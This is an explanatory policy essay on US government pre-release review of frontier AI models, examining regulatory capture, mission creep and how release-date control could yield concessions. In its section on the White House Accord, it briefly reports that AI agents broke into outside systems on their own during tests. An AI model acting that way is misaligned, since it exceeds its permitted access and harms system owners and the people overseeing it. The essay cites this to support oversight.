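# Regulatory Capture and Mission Creep in Government Pre-Release Review of AI Models

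## What are pre-release review, regulatory capture and mission creep?

Pre-release review is the examination of an AI model by a government, or by someone working for it, before the model's general release. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and reviewers mostly want to know whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. In June 2026, United States President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed federal agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework through which developers could give them access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Ten days after the signing, officials used an export control directive, an order restricting foreign nationals' access to a technology,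 to bar all foreign nationals from two models that customers were already using. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everybody to comply. Officials who can delay or remove a model can also ask its developer for something in return for allowing it, so their conduct now matters as well as the developer's.

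Scholars of older regulators have named two ways a regulator can go wrong. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the firms it regulates. Mission creep occurs when a power spreads to purposes, products or people outside its original justification.

### Who can stop a release

Governments involve themselves in model releases to different degrees, and people call most of this involvement "review". In each case, it is useful to ask who can stop the release and on what grounds.

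When testing is voluntary, only the developer can stop it, for any reason or none. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by agreement, and a developer can decline by withholding its model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute was not expected to get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. Executive Order 14409 also provides for voluntary testing, at least on paper. Its text disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

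Notification adds a duty to disclose but leaves the release decision with the developer. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, includes notification requirements. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, developers would have to publish a report on a new frontier model's risks, and what they had done about them, no later than its deployment. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports would go to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, which has since become CAISSI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's duties largely mirror recent state laws. A duty to report doesn't give officials the power to block a release, though an alarming report might embarrass a developer into holding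 a model back.

A waiting period lets the government delay a release but not refuse it. The developer hands over the model and may launch it when the period ends, whatever the examiners conclude. The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, works partly this way. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would get 30 days with a model and possibly 30 more, and a developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline. If the NSA finished on time, however, deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, which is close to a veto.

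Under a licensing regime, nobody may release a model until an agency gives permission, and the agency can refuse if the developer fails to meet its safety standard. The United States has no such rule for frontier models, though a Senate bill from December 2024, which lapsed, came close to proposing one. AGORA's summary, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), describes a new AI Safety Review Office and a ban on deploying models that posed national security risks. Licensing still has serious advocates. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of an approval regime for frontier AI, with several preparatory steps first.

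Recall happens after release, when people already use the model. In the June case, the government cited national security authorities, and Anthropic reported that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly that the executive can now block a model or pull it from the market without a specific statute, published reasons, fixed criteria or an appeal.

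These degrees are hard to separate in practice, so a scheme's label indicates little about how much leverage officials have. A developer that may legally skip a voluntary test will hesitate to do so if the same government can recall the model a week after launch. Customers can also add pressure. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of a compliance firm, predicted that participation could become "an unofficial requirement even when it's not legally mandated". That would be de facto licensing, which works like a licence requirement even though no rule imposes one.

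### What counts as capture

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have long associated it with him.

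Stigler starts from the power to coerce, the one resource that the state does not share with any citizen. An industry with political influence does better to ask for control over who may enter than for cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would share it. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. The AI counterpart would be a review whose burden established developers can bear and newcomers cannot. Horwitz thought the 2026 framework would be easier for large companies to navigate.

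Showing who gains from a rule does not establish why the rule exists. An otherwise appreciative essay in ProMarket lists Stigler's famous line first among his article's weaknesses because it is overstated. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) criticise Stigler's method of deducing a policy's intended effects from its actual effects, which he recommended in a later note. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, will nearly always succeed.

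Carpenter and Moss therefore require anyone who claims capture to show three things. First, they must state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could refute. Second, they must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must show that the industry intended the shift and pursued it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, since evidence that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough.

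One of their historical cases shows how much this excludes. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to share the railways' views. The letter is a prediction by one observer who may have had an interest in the matter, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the first national regulators were captured. Testing the prediction requires evidence of how the commission acted.

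Suppose that examiners clear a new AI model in three days and the developer is delighted. The model may be harmless. The examiners might also have made a mistake or lacked the staff to look harder, but that would be a failure of review, not capture. To establish capture, a critic would need to show, for example, that the model had a flaw a sound review would have made the developer fix, that the examiners ignored the flaw when they cleared the model, and that the developer worked to have it ignored.

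The first showing this test requires is the hardest to make. Engstrom (2013) observes that people can frame virtually any policy position as serving the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed. That helps less with the American review of AI models, which rests on an executive order. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the White House has not released the voluntary framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding the standard, which they would need to show that a clearance departed from it. Carpenter and Moss also concede that requiring proof of intent may cause them to miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

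Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation but leave the public better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or entirely replacing the regulation. They expect some weak capture nearly everywhere. Evidence that developers had softened an AI review would therefore be a reason to repair it, but only sometimes a reason to abolish it. Capture can also reduce regulation, as when firms weaken rules that cost them money, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An AI developer might want a heavy review that keeps rivals out or a light one that finds nothing, depending on its position in the market.

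### Three failures that pull in different directions

Debate about AI review often runs together three things that can go wrong. An invented case of each may help to keep them apart.

*Firms steer the reviewer.* A developer's new model can guide a beginner through breaking into hospital software. The developer presses the testing centre to count only attacks that the model completes without human help. The centre agrees, so the model passes.

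*Politicians steer the reviewer.* Two developers submit models with the same test results. An aide to the president tells the centre to clear the model from the developer whose chief executive campaigned for the president, and to keep asking questions about the other.

A review's remit can widen without anyone lobbying or making threats. For example, examiners might check whether a model could be used in cyberattacks and find little. Because they already have the model on their machines, they then ask the developer for figures on its likely effect on employment. At the next release, they ask for changes to how it answers questions about elections.

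The first failure leads to lax approval, the second to selective refusal, and the third to a growing list of demands. People who fear only the first will want to give the reviewer more power, which makes the other two worse.

The second case is political capture, in which the officials who control a regulator steer it towards their own private or partisan interests. Carpenter and Moss write mainly about capture by industry, though they allow that other interests, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator too. Applying the idea to officeholders goes beyond their text. Stigler had noticed the possibility, writing that an industry may use the state for its own purposes or be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes".

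Real cases can mix the three. The Associated Press reported, in a story that El Comercio ran in Peru as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU.*, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Some critics feared that the White House was politicising safety decisions and that somebody might alter or silence the centre's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Those are separate charges and would need separate evidence. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

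### When a wider remit is legitimate

A review that never changed would soon be useless, because models acquire dangerous abilities that nobody had in mind when the review began. Executive Order 14409 covers "advanced cyber capabilities". The American AI Security Act would have the NSA also test whether models can help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. If the Act passed, this much wider remit would be adaptation, because legislators proposed it openly and tied it to a stated danger, and Congress could have voted it down. It would be mission creep if the NSA's examiners began the same biological tests now on their own initiative, using models that developers had lent them for cyber testing, even if the tests were sensible.

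Two questions help sort such cases. The first is whether a condition reduces the risk that justified the review. Requiring the developer to close a loophole that lets users obtain working attack code plainly does, so it falls within a cyber review. A demand for a new factory in a particular state is an unrelated concession, meaning something a firm gives officials in exchange for approval but that does not make the model any safer in the respect under review. Officials will rarely admit that a condition is unrelated, and Engstrom's point about the public interest applies to "security" too. It therefore helps to insist that they explain exactly how the condition would make an attack less likely or less harmful.

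Where the answer is no, the second question is whether anyone with the authority to extend the review decided to extend it. A statute or an amended executive order within the president's legal powers would count as such a decision, but a phone call from an aide or a habit that examiners developed would not. Secrecy can make this question hard for outsiders to answer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the classified process and thresholds in the 2026 order give the government some discretion to expand or narrow its review without public notice or consultation.

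An extension of the review can be open and lawful and still be bad. For example, a president could sign an order widening the review to punish a company that had crossed him. The order would satisfy the second question, but it would be political capture. Proving this would require the kind of evidence about intent and action that Carpenter and Moss ask for to show capture by industry.

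## How does US review of frontier models work, and how has its scope changed?

Executive Order 14409 takes up three pages of the Federal Register, and only one of its five sections covers model review. Most of the rest is about defending government and private networks against attackers who use AI. The review section leaves much to officials' discretion.

### What the order provides

Three departments lead the process: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to develop the classified benchmarking process, which tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

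Under the Federal Register text, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, and several other officials. Those words follow a clause about the threshold, so the director clearly sets it. The director probably also designates individual models, although the provision on developers' requests mentions only "the Federal Government". The Commerce Department, whose testing centre had agreements with developers from 2024, has only a consulting role.

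A participating developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. That release may come well before the public one. If a company planned to release its model to banks and utilities on 1 March and to everyone else on 15 March, officials could have it from 30 January, 44 days before the public.

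The government also works with the developer to choose the trusted partners, which gives officials a say in which firms get early access, as Tom's Hardware noted. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help. Early access for a hospital reduces the risk under review if the hospital uses the model to find holes in its software before criminals have the same model. But the order contains no criteria for distinguishing that hospital from a contractor whose owner is friendly with an official and whose access may not reduce that risk.

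The order also does not specify what happens if the tests reveal a danger. It gives officials no power to delay a release, and it does not require anyone to publish the results or name the developers who took part.

The order's disclaimer of licensing authority applies only to "this section", and a later provision preserves departments' existing authority under other laws. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a power to block a model, but they can cite other laws, as they did with the export control directive ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the review had become a licensing requirement could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

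Commentators agree on the order's wording but disagree about where it leads. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence because the order invokes no statute that would support one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* emphasises that the order rejects an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines, but builds the benchmark that a mandatory regime would need. Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), preferred the voluntary design to licensing but warned that it could become de facto gatekeeping that favours incumbents or gives future administrations too much leverage. These views are compatible, because a good benchmark makes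 a review more accurate and also makes it easier for a later government to attach a veto.

Agencies that examine a model, including the NSA, may also want to use it. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The report adds that developers who take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and earlier safety tests. Some of those questions would help an agency judge cyber risk, but others might mainly interest an agency that wants to use the model.

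### Was any draft mandatory?

In May, Trump had walked away from an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days of access to a model. Accounts differ on whether that draft was mandatory, partly because officials were discussing stronger ideas at the same time. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two of them. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated licensing similar to the Food and Drug Administration's. The administration also seemed to be considering requiring companies to share their models before general release. The industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas.

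Neither idea was in the draft that CSIS describes, which "only proposed voluntary model sharing". Trump therefore probably replaced a voluntary 90-day scheme with a voluntary 30-day one. Officials may have written a mandatory version before that draft, but CSIS doesn't mention one.

Some critics call the signed order mandatory in practice. By 26 June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed that the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI that month had vindicated its author's description of the scheme as "de facto involuntary", made when Trump signed the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in August from the other side of politics. Their claim is about how officials behave, so the order's wording cannot refute it, but the claim also cannot prove that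 a mandatory draft existed.

### The review before 2026

US review of frontier models began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. The tests were to cover biological and cyber risks and wider effects on society. The agreement did not give the government the right to examine the models itself.

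Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, legally required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. They had to report their training activities, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The requirement covered models that might escape human control, or that might help people mount cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

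That was a wide remit, but the department could only demand a report, not stop a release. The president had also extended the remit openly, in a published order under a statute he named, and the reports bore directly on the dangers listed. Developers could work out in advance whether they had to report, because the threshold was public and based on a count of computing operations. The 2026 threshold probably tracks danger more closely, because a small model can be better at hacking than a large one, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold.

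The government arranged to test models itself in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, and the two bodies tested an Anthropic model together that autumn. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. The agreements widened the review by giving officials direct access to models. They passed the test of authority in a limited way, because the institute and the companies had openly agreed to the access but no statute or court backed the terms.

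Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting duty but left the testing agreements in place. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems. For American developers, the scope of review narrowed because the mandate no longer covered broader safety questions.

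In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI as well. This brought more developers into the review, but an agreement with a new company does not by itself add a new risk to the review. Testing more firms can even reduce one kind of leverage officials have, because it is harder for them to single out a developer when they test all its rivals.

A few weeks later, Order 14409 confined the new framework to advanced cyber capabilities, leaving out the biological and chemical risks that CAISI had been told to study, but gave the central decision to an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model's behaviour reflects human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Trump made that change by published order, so it passes the test of authority, but classifying the benchmark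 made later changes harder to see.

### The framework that nobody published

The departments met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed the framework was final but had given no details of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, pointed out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House could therefore publish the framework without declassifying anything.

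It is unclear how much even the developers knew. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, written shortly before officials briefed the companies on 4 August, reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms.

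The most substantial leak was that the framework would exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed this to three unnamed people. These models did not yet match the best American systems, so exempting them may have added little risk at the time. But the exemption would depend on how a developer distributes a model rather than on what the model can do, which is the basis of the order's threshold. An open-weight model good enough at hacking to cross that threshold would therefore be exempt, even though no government could recall it once people had copied it.

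The White House had still not released the framework in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that month that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If an examiner asks a developer for something new, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework allows the request.

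### Who gets to test first

A recent US request prompted Conner's question about foreign governments. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

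An unnamed American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review models and secure US systems before partners received the models. The official said this had "been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the official's account only if American testers had seen Astra first.

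The request has some connection to cyber risk. If a model can find unknown vulnerabilities in American software, each additional organization with access raises the chance of a leak, and a short head start gives defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities. The case is weaker here because the organization is a friendly government's testing body, which might find dangers that American examiners had missed.

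The request is weaker on authority. Order 14409 provides for joint selection of trusted partners, and officials might have argued that UK AISI was one of them. But under the order, the government asks developers for access before those partners receive a model, and the order contains no instruction to withhold models from an allied government. A White House office extended the review's scope by making a request, without any published decision. The companies could refuse, but the administration had already forced one of them to switch off two models.

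The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, said that the administration had withdrawn the request, ending the extension. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the claim rests on the Telegraph's reporting alone. If the report is right, officials can drop an informal demand as easily as they make one, and nothing prevents them from making it again.

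### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The review under Order 14409 remained limited to cyber capabilities, but a separate arrangement addressed other risks. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatory companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

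The second of those pledges concerns alignment, which Order 14409 does not mention. The order mainly addressed the risk that people would use a capable model to break into computers. But during 2026 AI agents had also broken into outside systems on their own during tests, which was a good reason to examine models' behaviour as well as their capabilities. The extension to alignment passes the test of relevance if the aim is to protect against cyberattacks in general, because an agent that attacks a hospital without instructions does the same damage as one that a criminal directs.

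Alignment is harder to measure than attack capability, which examiners can test by counting how many attacks a model completes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings in which researchers obtained them. A standard that nobody can measure well leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it, which under the Accord would be the companies and the auditors they hire. The scope of review therefore grew while the government's direct role in it shrank.

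Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and three other senior officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The White House had by then released nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord, which appears to have no legal force.

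The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its charter calls for addressing AI threats while preventing overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal description relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the president's science council. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published on the conservative news site RedState, reports that the study covers cybersecurity and essential infrastructure; biological risks and technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses; and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. The Force also set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure protection, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's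 *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

The task force's leaders have talked as though firmer duties were coming, although studying biological risk does not yet amount to reviewing models for it. Reuters reported that the task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) shows that a week later it was still only considering mandatory rules. In an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that developers must test products before release and that the government might verify their claims independently. He also urged technology companies to deal with their data centres' demand for electricity and water. He did not tie this to the release of any model, so it is not a case of the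 government using review to obtain an unrelated concession, but it does suggest that one body can raise many subjects with the same few companies.

On 3 December the task force met the Accord's six signatories and set deadlines for the pledges. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring alignment "around critical areas" to keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place, and each would aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

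IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor, noted that after the meeting nobody had yet fully defined the main term, "critical areas". The Accord will remain close to the risk that prompted it if the term covers only unexpected access to computer systems, but if officials and companies later add political content or employment, they will have widened the pledge without signing a new one.

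### Wider, narrower or only moved

The scope of the review has narrowed at some steps and widened at others. Trump narrowed it openly in January 2025, when he ended the reporting duty, and again in June 2026, when he confined the new framework to cyber capabilities. The review has also spread to more developers, and the Accord has brought alignment back through promises that the companies signed. Of the steps that widened the review, the request about UK AISI looks most like mission creep, because officials extended their reach with no published decision. The August framework might contain other examples, but it is secret, so this cannot be checked.

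Decision-making authority has shifted more consistently than the list of risks has. In 2024, a testing body in the Commerce Department examined models under signed agreements. By autumn 2026, the NSA set the threshold, a White House office had tried to decide which governments could test models, and a task force reporting to the president was drafting recommendations.

| Date | Instrument | Risks covered | Who decides | Can a developer refuse? | Effect on scope |
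|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | Biological, cyber and wider social effects | Developers | Yes | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control | Commerce receives reports; developers decide on release | Not the reports | Widened, by published order |
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | AI safety risks, including cyber and biological | AI Safety Institute tests; developers decide on release | Yes | Widened, by agreement |
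| January 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | None; the reporting duty ends | President | Nothing to refuse | Narrowed |
| June 2025 | Renaming as CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical; foreign systems | Commerce sets priorities; developers decide on release | Yes | Narrowed for US developers |
| May 2026 | Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI's existing remit | CAISI tests; developers decide on release | Yes | Widened to more developers |
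| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | NSA director sets threshold; developers decide on release | Yes, on paper | Narrowed in risks; moved towards the NSA |
| August 2026 | Unpublished framework | Cyber; open-weight models exempt, according to unnamed sources | Terms unpublished | Yes, officially | Unclear; narrower if the exemption exists |
| September 2026 | Request about UK AISI | Security of US systems | Office of the National Cyber Director | Yes, formally | Widened without published authority; reportedly reversed in October |
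| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Capabilities and alignment, with cyberattack prominent | Companies, with outside auditors | Yes | Widened in risks; moved towards companies |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Studying cyber, biological and control risks | Force advises the president | No binding duty yet | No change yet; could widen |
| 3 December 2026 | Accord deadlines | Alignment in undefined "critical areas" | Companies, in talks with the Force | Yes, legally | No new risk; firmer dates |

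## How could control over a release date yield unrelated concessions?

Federal officials have no licensing power over frontier models, but several offices can affect when a model reaches customers. Economists and lawyers have explained how officials might use that kind of influence to obtain favours. The officials need not be unusually dishonest, and they may never have to make a threat aloud.

By the time a review begins, the developer has already paid to train its model. Suppose, with invented figures, that training cost $1 billion and the developer expects to earn $1.2 billion from the model after running costs. Before training, it would have dropped the project if it had expected officials to demand concessions worth more than $200 million. After training, it would give up almost the whole $1.2 billion rather than abandon the model, because abandoning it would not recover the training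 cost. Economists call these earnings quasi-rents, meaning returns on an investment the firm has already made.

Each day of delay reduces the developer's earnings, but the official who orders the delay loses very little. She may feel safer waiting, since the public would blame her for a disaster that followed a hasty clearance but might never notice the harm caused by a slow one. She can therefore offer the developer an earlier release and ask for something in return.

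The legal scholar Fred McChesney set out the general theory in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987). Stigler and his followers had studied firms that pay for favours, such as protection from competitors. McChesney added the case in which firms pay officials not to impose a loss, which he called rent extraction. In *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (2002), he illustrated it with a proposed tax of one dollar on a six-pack of beer. The tax would reduce brewers' returns on their plants and advertising, so they would pay legislators up to the amount of that loss to drop it. American politicians called the bills they introduced for this purpose "milker bills".

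Where the law bars cash payments, McChesney expected firms to offer endorsements, keep a plant open in a politician's district, or stay silent about legislation they would otherwise oppose. If an AI developer stayed silent about a bill in exchange for a quick clearance, the trade would not appear in its accounts.

The theory fits AI review badly in one respect, because a hold on a dangerous model protects people. McChesney usually treated the threatened measure as a burden with no public benefit, so he thought that a payment to avoid it could leave society better off. If an official lifted a justified hold because the developer had promised to build a factory, the public would lose the protection.

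### The price of refusing

A developer that receives a demand can compare the cost of agreeing with the expected cost of refusing. It will accept a concession costing *c* if

*c* ≤ *q* × (*D* × *m* + *L*)

Here *q* is the added probability of a hold if the developer refuses. If the developer estimates a 10% chance of a hold when it agrees and 30% when it refuses, *q* is 0.2. *D* is the length of the hold in days, and *m* is the margin lost per day, counting only profit the developer will never recover. *L* is the lasting loss of business to rivals, for example from customers who sign long contracts elsewhere during the hold.

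All the figures in this table are invented.

| *q* | *D* (days) | *m* ($ million per day) | *L* ($ million) | Largest acceptable concession ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 25 |

Cutting the hold from 30 days to 10 lowers the price of refusing by less than half, because the calculation keeps *L* at $200 million. In practice *L* would probably fall too, since rivals would have less time to win customers. On these figures, a safeguard that halved *q*, the chance of retaliation, would lower the price to $50 million, which is slightly lower than a ten-day limit would bring it.

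The result is the most a developer would accept, and an official might ask for much less. The formula also treats each release as a separate event. If yielding now would invite more demands at later launches, the developer should add them to *c*, which gives it more reason to refuse. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, a review of McChesney's book on the subject, doubted that paying was usually the better strategy. He asked whether politicians could carry out their threats if firms refused.

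Officials may never need to carry out a threat to block a model. As McChesney noted, a politician must convince firms that he would bear a short-term loss to gain more later, but firms that believe him are less likely to test the threat. A record of blocked models would therefore leave out the cases in which officials' leverage worked best. But an empty record would not prove that officials have leverage, because a review that gave them none would produce the same record.

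McChesney looked at drug companies' share prices for signs that threats had an effect even when nobody carried them out. The companies faced price controls under President Clinton's health plan. They lost value between Clinton's election and September 1994, when the Democrats dropped the plan for the time being, and did not regain it after the Republicans won that November. McChesney concluded, in a passage that Sidak quotes, that the firms had paid to avoid a law that never passed. The share prices are consistent with that explanation, but investors might also have expected price controls to return, or have changed their minds about the drug business for other reasons.

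### Why a few weeks matter

A release delay matters more to a firm when its lead over rivals is short. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-4 had led the group's capabilities index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, a 30-day hold would use up about 60% of a seven-week lead, and a 90-day hold would outlast it.

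These figures somewhat exaggerate the commercial stakes. The median counts each model separately, so a company that overtakes its own model ends one stay in first place and begins another. A model that drops to second place can also still earn a lot.

A hold on release also shortens a closed-model developer's lead over open-weight competitors. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A 30-day hold would erase about a quarter of that lead if open-weight models were not held too, and the August framework reportedly exempts them.

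If officials held every developer's model for the same 30 days, none would gain on the others and *L* would be small. Officials have the most leverage when they can hold one developer's model while its rivals release theirs.

### What raises the price

Vague criteria raise *q*. If the standard is a published test score, an official who wants to punish a refusal can do so only if the model fails the test. If the standard is "national security", she can nearly always find a concern, and the developer cannot show in advance that it has met the standard.

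Secrecy also makes retaliation easier, since outsiders cannot compare how reviewers treat different developers. Reviewers have good reason to hide some details, because publishing their attack tests could help attackers and let developers train models to pass. Secrecy can also affect what an official asks for. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argued that the need for secrecy makes corruption much more costly and distorting than taxation. An official may prefer that a developer build a data centre in the wrong place, even if a payment would cost the developer less, because the payment would be harder to hide.

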